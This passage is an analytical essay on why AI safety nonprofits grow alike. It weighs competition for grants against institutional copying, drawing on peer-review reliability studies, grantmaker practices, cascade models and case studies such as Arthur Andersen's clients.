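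Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than the others. This may be because specialists notice more things worth disagreeing about. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others, so a funder can't reduce it much by adjusting scores for harshness.

Other evidence shows more agreement than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of proposals to a European Union program, found very high agreement among reviewers, even before they met to discuss their scores. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several of the studies that found low agreement looked only at a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Reviewers who can easily tell strong applications from hopeless ones may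 still disagree about how to rank the strong ones. When researchers included the full range, reliability improved. But the narrow range doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had won funding, and their agreement was still low.

The narrow range of quality may be the relevant one here. First-time applications vary from excellent to incoherent, but a funder deciding which existing nonprofits to renew is choosing among organizations that have already passed review at least once.

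Agreement among reviewers is of little use unless their scores predict something. In a dataset of more than 130,000 NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records, institutions and experience, so reviewers knew something those measures didn't capture. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, roughly the range from which the NIH now chooses. Within that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH could fund half of these projects and chose them by score, a project in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being funded.

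We can put that number into the survival example. Suppose funders renew 58% of the nonprofits that did good research and 42% of the rest, and the practice still triples the chance of good research, from 25% to 75%. Funders then renew 54% of the nonprofits that use the practice and 46% of those that don't. After three rounds, users make up 62% of the survivors instead of 77%. Funders who judge research this poorly would still favor a better practice, but slowly, and a mild preference for some other practice would easily outweigh the effect.

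These comparisons may be unfair to reviewers. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that the NIH funds few applications with weaker scores, doesn't pick those few at random, and negotiates with applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found. A project might therefore do well because of a critical review. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations among 227 projects from a different program, so the weak NIH result may not hold everywhere. Citations are also only a stand-in for quality, since a safety paper can be cited hundreds of times without making any AI system safer.

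Judging a whole organization is harder than judging a proposal. In *Multiple Constituencies and the Social Construction of Nonprofit Organization Effectiveness*, Herman and Renz (1997) compared how board members, funders and senior managers rated the same local charities and found that the groups often disagreed substantially. They concluded that a nonprofit's effectiveness is partly a social judgment people form by talking to each other and looking for signs of good management. There may be no single fact about effectiveness that all the raters are trying to assess.

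In later work, Herman and Renz found that the charities with the best reputations used more of the procedures that practitioners considered correct. The procedures may work, or people who rate a charity may look for the procedures and infer from them that it is effective. Herman and Renz were wary of calling them "best practices". The same ambiguity applies to an AI safety nonprofit that funders admire and that does everything they expect.

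### How AI safety funders assess their grantees

The main AI safety funders publish some general criteria but rely on judgment. In mid-2025, the criteria that Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) used for AI governance grants included the applicant's track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks and "theory of change" (the steps by which the work is supposed to reduce the danger), as well as the project's cost and scale. It weighed them "holistically", without fixed points. Longview lists the questions it considers and attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends.

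At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average clears a threshold, which at one point was 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5. The managers don't have to base their scores on a common list of factors.

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how novel ideas tend to divide reviewers, which makes them less likely to win funding when scores are averaged. Under the LTFF's rule, a conventional project with scores of 3, 3 and 3 would pass at a threshold of 2.9, while an unconventional one with 5, 4 and −2 would average 2.3 and fail, even though two of the three managers preferred it. Repeated over many grants, a rule like this could narrow the range of research agendas without any funder wanting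 conformity.

Smaller programs are open about depending on particular people. Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* breaks down several grant programs into the five ingredients in its title. In one of them, grantmaking.ai, a donor put up $1 million and left judgments of taste to three people. We can't tell from this whether those three are better at spotting good research than another three would be.

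The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from the director of the Center for AI Policy, after five large funders had turned the group down. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, which used written rubrics. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. The AI safety funders gave him no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's rejection praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and he couldn't find out how it had judged them. He argued that without a rubric, grantmakers who came from research would drift toward funding research because it felt familiar.

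He had an obvious stake in the matter, and some funders answered him. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formalized criteria (several mainstream foundations do publish scoring rubrics) and said that the LTFF deliberately employs people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that groups would game any targets. If funders counted meetings with congressional staff, for instance, advocacy groups could schedule hundreds of pointless ones. A second LTFF manager had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe) they would avert. He had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses.

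The Norwegian evidence suggests that rubrics would help less than the critic hoped. Three of the four funders had shared a set of written criteria since 2019, and reviewers at all four scored applications on a seven-point scale, but they still disagreed a lot. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small improvements. Training reviewers may help somewhat. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 75 public health professors in which a short training video made scores more accurate and more consistent. But a more recent review that Hesselberg and colleagues cite found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

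A rubric would also change what competition rewards. It might stop a grantmaker from favoring old colleagues, but every applicant would then know which features earn points, so it would make sense to acquire them. A housing program can safely be judged by counting apartments because apartments are its purpose, but there is no equivalent count for research that might prevent a disaster in ten years. Without a rubric, applicants have to guess what funders want, most easily by looking at who got funded last year. Either way, nonprofits have a reason to become more alike that has little to do with whether their methods work.

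### Can a well-informed funder replace customers?

Defenders of the competitive explanation have a good reply to much of this. A specialist AI safety funder may follow the same nonprofit for years, read its papers, and talk to its staff and the people who use its work before deciding whether to pay for more, which is fairly close to what an experienced customer does. A science agency's reviewer might spend a few hours with a proposal and never think about it again.

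Some of the funders seem to work this way. According to the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, grantmakers advise nonprofits on strategy, suggest hires, and sometimes make the second half of a grant depend on reaching agreed milestones. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the program that became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 when the program was a side project of people associated with a Stanford student initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. A funder in this position can see how earlier cohorts turned out before paying for the next one.

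Training programs face something like a market test. If employers who know the field keep hiring a program's graduates, the graduates are probably good at the work those employers want done. An AI company that keeps using a nonprofit's testing software presumably finds it useful. When outsiders use what a nonprofit produces but could do without it, competition may well reward effective practices.

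Research that nobody uses directly is a harder case. Repeated observation improves a judgment only if the errors differ each time. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow a distinction between occasion noise, which comes from judging the same thing differently on different days, and pattern noise, which comes from how a particular judge reacts to a particular kind of case. Judging a nonprofit every year for nine years would average out occasion noise, but not a grantmaker's tendency to overrate interpretability, for example, because that mistake would affect all nine judgments.

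A mistaken research program can also keep producing papers that look much like good ones, so its funder may never learn of the mistake. A funder that helped design a nonprofit is also no longer a detached judge of it, because when it later renews the nonprofit's grant, it is partly judging its own work. Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes write up an idea for a new organization and then look for people to found it. One member of its technical team has said that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by steering applicants toward more ambitious or better-targeted plans. This may well produce better nonprofits than waiting for proposals to arrive.

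Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than the usual standard, and relatively little from choosing well among borderline ones. If that's right, failing to tell decent applicants apart may not affect a funder's results much. It is a bigger problem for the competitive explanation, which depends on funders dropping slightly worse nonprofits and keeping slightly better ones.

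A comment under *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* proposes that grantmakers assess themselves as venture capitalists do, by asking what fraction of the best nonprofits they funded and how early. An investor eventually learns which companies were the best, because some of them make a fortune. In AI safety, we'd have to ask someone which nonprofits were the best, and the people with the most informed opinions are usually other funders and the researchers they pay. A grantmaker could therefore score very well just by being early to fund the nonprofits that everyone else later came to admire.

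The small number of grantmakers also matters. The same former grantmaker estimated in March 2026, with low confidence, that between 30 and 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. In a market with thousands of separate buyers, a product's survival depends on many people's judgments, so one buyer's odd taste hardly matters. With only a few dozen grantmakers, many of whom know each other, a shared misjudgment could steer a large part of the field.

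Funders are most like customers when they judge the parts of the work they can observe. A grantmaker who follows a nonprofit for three years will find out whether it finishes projects, keeps its staff and tells the truth about its setbacks. Competition for grants probably favors nonprofits that manage these things well, and may explain why they manage them in similar ways. It explains less well why they choose similar research agendas, because a funder can know a nonprofit for years without learning which agenda will turn out to matter.

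### How often do AI safety nonprofits close?

Selection also requires some organizations to fail, and few failures are on record. In the survival example, only 14 of the original 100 nonprofits are left after three rounds. The 2025 list of technical AI safety organizations includes three that had closed and 66 that were still active. Assuming steady growth between the dates with known counts, the listed organizations were active for a combined total of about 200 years between the end of 2020 and September 2025. Even if all three closures happened in that period, the closure rate was only about 1.5% a year.

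A closure rate that low can hardly change a field. Suppose half the organizations use a practice and never close, while 3% of the others close each year, for an overall rate of about 1.5%. After five years, the share of organizations using the practice has risen from 50% to 54%.

The true closure rate must be higher, because web searches miss organizations whose websites have vanished. If it were five times as high and still only non-users closed, users' share would reach 69% in five years, a substantial change. But it is unlikely that only non-users would close.

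The closures we know about don't look much like tests of research quality either. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of a university rather than a charity, closed in 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty. By the institute's account, the faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020. The Center for AI Policy stopped work in 2025 because it couldn't pay its staff. Judgments of quality played some part, since Open Philanthropy had doubts about the center's lobbying record. But Open Philanthropy also said it had an especially high bar for groups with the center's legal status, because donations to them get less favorable tax treatment. The center kept its legal entity and website in case money turned up later, so a count based on websites could easily miss its closure.

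Selection may be much stronger at the point of entry. Proposals that never get funded don't appear on lists of failed organizations. Of the 66 technical organizations active in 2025, 30 had opened since the start of 2023. Suppose half of the 36 older ones used some practice, and 24 of the 30 newcomers did because funders mostly backed those that planned to use it. The practice would then have spread from 50% to 64% of the field without any organization closing or changing its practices.

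This selection happens before a nonprofit has done any research, so funders can't be rewarding its results. They have to judge it by its plan, its founders' reputations and how closely the proposal resembles what they already believe works. The competitive explanation could still be right if funders are applying lessons from older organizations that used the practice and did well.

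## Can organizations copy each other because a practice works?

Yes, so evidence that AI safety nonprofits copy each other doesn't by itself support the institutional explanation. A director might start a fellowship because a rival's fellowship turned out good researchers, as the competitive explanation predicts. She may be wrong that the fellowship works, in which case the nonprofits grow more alike because of her mistake, without any pressure from funders or professional norms.

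DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic isomorphism, copying under uncertainty, includes two motives without separating them. Some directors copy a practice to look proper, which is plainly institutional. Others copy it because they think another organization has found something useful. Even if they are wrong, this is much closer to competitive isomorphism, in which organizations rationally match their rivals.

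### Why a practice spread and whether it works

Why an organization adopted a practice is a separate question from whether the practice works. Here, a practice "works" if it helps the organization do its job, rather than raise money. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| | The practice works | The practice doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted because it seemed effective | Iowa farmers plant hybrid corn | Surgeons routinely remove children's tonsils |
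| Adopted because others expected it | A charity hires an auditor to satisfy a funder, and the auditor catches a costly error | A television station reorganizes to look businesslike and ends up duplicating services |

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) discusses the spread of hybrid corn and of tonsillectomy. Between 1928 and 1941, Iowa farmers took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and the reason they gave most often for adopting it was that their neighbors had. They were copying a practice that worked. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children fairly routinely for decades, although no controlled study supported the practice and most of the operations were unnecessary. In 1938, the tonsillectomy rate was half the national rate in some English regions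 and three times as high as the national rate in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was differences in medical opinion. The surgeons' motive is less certain than the result, because professional norms may also have influenced them.

The television station example comes from DiMaggio and Powell, and the auditor example is invented. The charity would have hired the auditor even if audits never caught anything, so a practice that works may still have spread for institutional reasons.

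A practice's effectiveness is still some evidence of why it was adopted, because directors who choose practices by their results should end up with more good ones than directors who choose by appearances. But a single practice is weak evidence either way, and different nonprofits may have adopted it for different reasons. Abrahamson (1991) likewise argued in *Managerial Fads and Fashions* that processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with others that spread inefficient ones.

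### What do organizations look at when they copy?

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguishes three ways organizations choose what to copy. In frequency imitation, an organization does what many others do. In trait imitation, it copies organizations that are large or generally successful, without checking what the practice did for those organizations. In outcome imitation, it copies a practice that seems to have produced good results.

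Haunschild and Miner tested the distinction on 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A company that wants to buy another often hires an investment bank to advise it, and it may struggle to judge how skilled a bank is. But each deal has a measurable premium, which is how much the buyer paid above the target's market value. Buyers want a low premium, so the researchers could check whether companies chose banks that many others had used, banks that prominent companies had used, or banks whose earlier clients had paid low premiums.

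Companies imitated each other in all three ways, each independently of the others. But they learned from premiums only when the results were extremely clear. According to *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), a summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business, some companies still chose banks with a record of high premiums, and Haunschild thought they did so because those banks were well known and successful.

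When companies found it hard to value the target or judge a bank's skill, they relied more on how many others had used the bank. According to the Stanford summary, they also learned less from premiums in these conditions, though the study's abstract reports that uncertainty strengthened outcome imitation in some cases. In a synthesis of 51 studies, Heugens and Lander similarly found that imitation was associated with greater similarity among organizations mainly because of frequency imitation (copying what many others do), while trait and outcome imitation had weaker effects.

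Outcome imitation depends on results that outsiders can see soon enough to use and can trace to the practice. Premiums meet these conditions fairly well. Fellowships meet them partly. A director can find out within a year or two how many of a rival's fellows got jobs in AI safety, but a program that admits only excellent applicants might place them all without having taught them anything. Research agendas hardly meet the conditions at all, since nobody can yet observe how much an agenda has reduced the danger from AI. Directors can therefore copy each other's recruiting methods on the basis of results, but if they copy a research agenda, they mostly have to go by how many others work on it and who they are.

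The three cues also tend to occur together. Staw and Epstein (2000) describe how business writers and consultants promoted techniques such as total quality management by pointing to their wide use at prestigious companies and their part in success stories. A manager might not be able to say which of these cues had been persuasive.

### How sensible copying can mislead a whole field

Copying a practice because many organizations use it can be reasonable. If ten directors have looked into a practice and adopted it, they probably know something about whether it works. But *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and independent work by Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a whole population can make the wrong choice when everyone reasons this way.

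Suppose nonprofit directors decide one after another whether to adopt a new hiring test, which has an even chance of working. Each director runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability p, say 0.7. Each can see what earlier directors decided but not how their trials went.

The first director follows the result of her own trial. The second can infer that result from her decision. If his trial gave the same result, he makes the same decision. If it gave the opposite result, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

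If the first two directors both adopt the test, the third should adopt it whatever her own trial showed. A bad result would cancel the first director's good one, but the second director's choice would still count in the test's favor, because he was more likely to adopt after a good trial than after a bad one. The others therefore learn nothing about her trial from her decision. The fourth director has the same evidence she had, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, in which each person does best by following earlier choices, whatever their own evidence. If the first two directors both reject the test, nobody ever adopts it. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third director is in the same position as the first.

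Now suppose the test is good. The first two directors both adopt it if both their trials go well (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or if only the first director's does and the coin favors adoption (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105). That gives 59.5%. They both reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two directors face the same odds. A cascade almost always starts quickly: the chance that ten directors go by without one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. The long-run chance that the field rejects a good test is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), about 25%. For any p it is

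(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The chance that the field adopts a bad test is the same. The table compares it with two alternatives, one in which directors ignore each other and one in which fifteen directors share their results and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of one trial | Chance of error using only one's own trial | Long-run chance of a wrong cascade | Chance of error if 15 directors pool their trials |
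|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

If each director's own judgment is right 70% of the time, copying is reasonable for her because it cuts her chance of error from 30% to 25%. If directors ignored each other, about 30% of the organizations in every field would choose wrongly. But when they copy, nearly all the organizations in a field make the same choice, which is right in about three quarters of fields and wrong in the rest. The resulting similarity has nothing to do with legitimacy, and it is poor evidence that the practice works, even though every director was trying to find out whether it does.

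Banerjee gives an extreme example of how copying can waste information. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion very slightly favors restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one person whose tip favors A arrives first and goes in. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing new from her choice, and everyone ends up at A.

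He concludes that a population can do better if the first few people have to choose without seeing what the others did. A funder could arrange something similar by paying several nonprofits to test a practice before any of them learned what the others had decided.

A respected leader can increase the waste. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the most accurate information chooses first, and everyone knows it, everyone else copies that choice immediately, so the field relies on one person's trial.

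Funders can start cascades too. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper and becomes more inclined to reject it. A grantmaker who hears that two other funders turned down a nonprofit has the same reason to say no, even if they judged the proposal favorably themselves. Only a few dozen people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, so it would not take many such decisions to shut a nonprofit out of funding.

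But cascades are easy to break because so little information supports them. If trials are right 75% of the time, directors settle on the right choice in 81% of cases. If an average of ten more trial results become public per thousand decisions, that rises to 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the corn yielded three times as much. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse.

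Conformity enforced by penalties becomes harder to break as more people join. So if a single good study led many nonprofits to drop a shared practice, that would suggest they had been relying on each other's judgment and not simply obeying a funder.

### Copying the winners

People in the cascade models reason perfectly from limited evidence. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulates firms that follow a cruder rule, imitating their most successful peers when they believe they are failing. This rule produces waves of adoption even when the practices are worthless.

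Suppose 20 of 100 firms use a worthless practice, and luck alone decides which firm does best each year. The top firm has a 20% chance of being a user. If it is one, struggling firms copy the practice, and once 60 firms use it, the top firm has a 60% chance of being a user. So the more popular the practice becomes, the more often it appears to succeed. It also disappoints more firms, which then look for another winner to copy, so the fad may not last.

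*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) compares these assumptions with what managers said about benchmarking teams, which study other companies' methods. The managers said they were trying to solve problems and improve performance, and drew heavily on success stories, much as the simulation assumes. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, whether or not those firms were the top performers. The managers may have overstated how much they cared about performance, since these were their own accounts.

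The effect of imitation also depends on whether the leader changes. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) simulated firms that copy the best performer. Imitators came across a variety of practices when the lead kept changing hands, but mostly copied one firm when it stayed ahead for a long time. If AI safety researchers admire the same two or three organizations year after year, imitation is likely to narrow the range of practices in the field, even if everyone is sincerely looking for better methods.

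Copying whatever is common, instead of copying winners, is also risky. In *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, Posen and colleagues (2020) found in a simulation that it can spread bad practices under some conditions. A practice may also stop working as it spreads. *Coevolution in Management Fashion* models firms and consultants that each copy their best-performing peers. In the model, low-quality consultants enter the market for a popular innovation and undermine it. If later fellowships similarly have weaker applicants and mentors, a study of the early ones would overstate how well the later ones work.

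Copying can still help when no organization knows more than the others. Park and Puranam, in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, argue from simulations that it can correct for known weaknesses in learning from one's own experience. For instance, a nonprofit whose first workshop went badly through bad luck might never run another unless it saw another nonprofit's workshop succeed.

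### Learning only from survivors

Even a director who studies results carefully may misjudge which practices work if she studies only surviving organizations. Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this can make risky practices look effective when they have no effect on average performance.

Suppose 50 nonprofits choose cautious projects and all score 50 on some measure of results. Another 50 choose risky projects, and half of them score 90 while the other half score 10. Both groups average 50. If the nonprofits that scored 10 shut down, the surviving risk-takers average 90, and the cautious nonprofits still average 50. Anyone who compares only the survivors will conclude that risky projects are far better.

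Marina Krakovsky, writing for Stanford's business school in 2004, reports that Denrell had the idea during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a founder would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Observers make the problem worse by calling a risky decision visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed.

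Directors can make this mistake even though the AI safety nonprofits on record rarely close. Denrell points out that evidence about failed strategies also disappears when organizations survive and change their approach. A nonprofit with a successful fellowship advertises it every year, while one that gives up on a fellowship may just take down the web page. A director who surveys the fellowships running today will probably miss some of the failures, even if every nonprofit that ran one is still open.

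Researchers who study imitation can make a similar mistake. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, note that studies in organization theory typically focus on widely adopted practices because more data on them are available. To learn why AI safety nonprofits copy some practices, researchers would also have to study the practices that a few nonprofits tried and no others copied.

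### How research nonprofits differ from the models

In the cascade models, people see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. AI safety researchers talk often, share drafts and move between organizations, so a director can often ask a colleague how a hiring test went. Honest answers bring the field closer to pooling its trials. If fifteen directors pooled trials that were each 70% accurate, the chance of error would fall to 5%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of thirty years of research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Welch and a new coauthor, concludes that learning from others can combine people's information efficiently but can also block it. AI safety nonprofits also compete for grants, however, so they have some reason to keep failed trials to themselves.

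Pooling judgments helps this much only if the errors differ, as with a grantmaker's repeated judgments. Fifteen directors who trained in the same fellowship and judge a hiring test by the same flawed method may all make the same mistake. Close contact helps these nonprofits share information, but it also makes them more likely to repeat each other's errors.

The simple cascade model also limits people to a yes-or-no choice. Banerjee points out that if people can adjust their choices finely enough to reveal what they know, later people can recover the information and the herd need not form. For example, others can tell how unsure a nonprofit is about a new research agenda if it spends 5% of its budget on it, but not if it renames itself after the agenda. Unlike the people in the model, nonprofits can also change their minds after seeing how a choice turned out, though this helps little when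 they can't see the results.

In these models, a choice that is right for one person is right for everyone, however many others make it. That assumption is reasonable for accounting software but not for research agendas, which can get crowded. Banerjee considers a version of his model in which the first person to find the right option earns more than those who follow, and suggests academia as an example. People then stick with their own ideas longer, but a lot of herding remains if the reward for being first isn't much larger than the reward for following. Research nonprofits that want credit for a discovery have a similar reason to avoid crowded topics, so if they crowd into one anyway, something else must be attracting them.

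The most important difference between Banerjee's diners and nonprofit directors is who rewards their choices. The diners eat the meal they choose, and Banerjee contrasts them with people in another model who are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. Nonprofit directors are more like the people in that other model, since their income depends on persuading funders. A director may lose more of her funders' confidence if an unusual method fails than if a standard method fails equally badly. She therefore has a reason to copy even if she thinks her own idea is slightly better, and to an outsider this looks just like copying to learn.

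Funders also affect what counts as success. In Strang and Macy's model, firms copy peers that perform well, and profits show how well a company performs. A nonprofit's most visible sign of success is its funding. Suppose a director wants to copy what works in AI safety, so she adopts the research agendas and fellowships of the organizations with the largest grants. If those organizations got their grants because funders liked fellowships, she has copied the funders' preferences without anyone asking her to.

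## What have studies found when they tested the two explanations against each other?

The results are mixed. Cities and hospitals that adopted a reform early seem mostly to have wanted its practical benefits, while late adopters seem to have been conforming to a norm. Liberal arts colleges that defied the norms of their field did no worse than the others and often did better. Companies that suddenly needed a new auditor showed no clear sign of copying their rivals. But nearly all of these findings could plausibly be explained another way, and the organizations studied had paying users or measurable results, which most AI safety research lacks.

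### Early and late adopters

Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how 167 American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Under the reform, a city hired its staff by examination, so politicians could no longer hand out jobs as favors. A few states required the reform, and cities there adopted it quickly. In other states, each city could decide for itself.

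Among the cities that had a choice, early adoption of civil service reform depended on local circumstances, such as a city's size and its share of immigrants. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the cities adopting before 1915 hoped the reform would solve specific problems they had. Later, the same characteristics no longer predicted which cities would adopt. By then, in their view, people expected any properly run city to have a civil service, so cities adopted one whether or not they had those problems.

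This fits Meyer and Rowan's idea that a practice can spread first because it works and later because everyone expects it. But Tolbert and Zucker inferred legitimacy, rather than measuring it, from the fact that local circumstances had stopped predicting adoption. At least two other processes would produce the same pattern.

In an informational cascade, local circumstances also stop mattering, but only because later cities think the earlier ones have shown that the reform works.

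A fall in costs could also explain why a city's need stops predicting when it adopts the reform, even if every city adopts because the reform is worth the cost. Suppose the reform is worth between 1 and 10 units to a city, depending on how bad its patronage problem is. At first it costs 7, because nobody has written the examinations or trained the administrators, so only cities with serious problems adopt it. Later the cost falls to 0.5. Every remaining city now gains from the reform, and the order in which they adopt it may depend on something unrelated to need, such as the date of an election.

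Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, measured what hospitals gained from adopting total quality management, a set of techniques for monitoring and improving routine work. They used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals, many of which had adopted it. Early adopters customized the techniques to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard version.

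This test is better than most because it measures efficiency and legitimacy separately. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, described how conformity can bring an organization resources and help it survive while making it less efficient. Survival records alone would not reveal the lost efficiency.

However, the hospitals chose when to adopt, and those with the most to gain had the most reason to go first. If the techniques would save one hospital 10% of its costs and another 2%, the first will probably adopt sooner even if both managers care only about costs. Smaller savings among late adopters therefore don't show that they had stopped caring about efficiency. Early adopters may also have customized the techniques because no standard version existed yet.

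The gain in legitimacy is harder to explain away, but it doesn't prove that managers adopted the standard version to gain legitimacy. A manager who adopted it because they believed other hospitals had tested it would have won the same approval as one who adopted it for show.

### Colleges that defied the norm

Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986, a period when legitimacy and demand conflicted in the field. By the field's norms, a liberal arts college offered a general education rather than training for particular jobs, but students increasingly wanted degrees that led to jobs.

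Many of the colleges added vocational and professional programs anyway. Local economic and demographic conditions and changes in what students wanted were good predictors of which colleges did so. The colleges became less alike over the period, and they generally didn't imitate the most prestigious ones. Those that broke with the norm did not lose enrollment or become more likely to close, and many benefited.

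This is the strongest evidence here against a general institutional explanation. The field had old and widely shared norms, and Kraatz and Zajac tracked it for fifteen years rather than comparing colleges at a single date. If institutional pressure always made organizations alike, these colleges should have converged.

The colleges also show how competition can make organizations differ when the effective practice varies from place to place. A college in a town that needed nurses had a reason to teach nursing, while one that drew wealthy students from across the country could keep its curriculum as it was.

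The college study has two weaknesses. First, it isn't obvious whose norms the colleges broke. Professors may have thought a business degree was beneath a liberal arts college, but parents and local employers may have thought it proper. In that case, the colleges lost legitimacy with one audience and gained it with another. Second, the result depends on the comparison group. A college that added business and nursing became less like a traditional liberal arts college, but it may have become more like a nearby public university.

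Enrollment also measures demand, not how well a college teaches. It matters to the competitive explanation because students pay tuition. A college that replaced Latin with accounting could see within a few years whether more students enrolled. If they did, their tuition would pay for the change even if other colleges disapproved. An AI safety nonprofit that takes up a research agenda its funders consider improper usually has no one else to pay for it.

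### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Organizations often do the same thing at the same time without copying each other, just as people running out of a burning building are each responding to the fire. *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, a 2021 paper by William Barnett, Xiao Xiao and Yi Zhou, criticizes institutional researchers for overlooking this.

They criticize, among others, a 2006 study by Michael Jensen of companies that dropped the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Jensen found that a company was more likely to leave Andersen if others had left, and concluded that companies that worried about their status were imitating each other. But Andersen was collapsing, so its clients had to leave whatever the others did.

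Andersen's collapse followed the Enron scandal. In October 2001, the energy company Enron reported an unexpected loss of about $1 billion, which drew attention to Andersen, its auditor. Andersen admitted that its staff had disposed of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that August.

Barnett, Xiao and Zhou used the same event to study where the clients went next. Companies normally change auditors for private reasons, such as wanting a more favorable opinion, and those reasons can distort any comparison. Here, a scandal at another company forced hundreds of companies to choose a new auditor at about the same time.

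Imitation would have led Andersen's clients to hire their rivals' auditors. Competitive exclusion would have led them to avoid those auditors, because an auditor learns about a company's main customers, future investments and research, and might leak this to another client.

The researchers studied 527 former clients, all of which moved to one of the four remaining large accounting firms. They ranked the companies in each industry by assets and counted the three just above and the three just below a client as its rivals. They then compared the four auditors each client could have chosen by whether each had audited any of those rivals in 2000. They controlled for the auditor's share of the client's industry and, in some versions, for the client's size, growth, profits and debt.

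In a follow-up, they tested whether 3,073 companies that already used one of the four firms were more likely to leave it in 2003 if a rival had just joined that firm from Andersen. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Test | Change in the odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an auditor that served any rival | −3% | −22% to +21% |
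| Choosing an auditor that served a larger rival | −8% | −24% to +13% |
| Choosing an auditor that served a smaller rival | −17.5% | −33% to +1% |
| Leaving an auditor after any rival arrived | +62% | +5% to +151% |
| Leaving an auditor after a smaller rival arrived | +43% | −21% to +159% |
| Leaving an auditor after a larger rival arrived | +61% | −8% to +182% |

Companies tended to avoid auditors that already worked for their smaller rivals. This makes sense if a large company has more to lose than a small one when secrets leak. The follow-up suggests that when rivals shared an auditor, the smaller one tended to leave. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou concluded that they had found competitive exclusion and no evidence of imitation.

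The effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. A company choosing at random among four auditors has a 25% chance of picking any one of them, or odds of 1 to 3. Lowering those odds by 17.5% reduces the chance to about 22%. In the follow-up, about 5% of companies changed auditors in 2003, and raising their odds by 61% increases the chance to between 7% and 8%. Roughly 200 companies saw a larger rival arrive, so the increase amounts to five or six extra departures.

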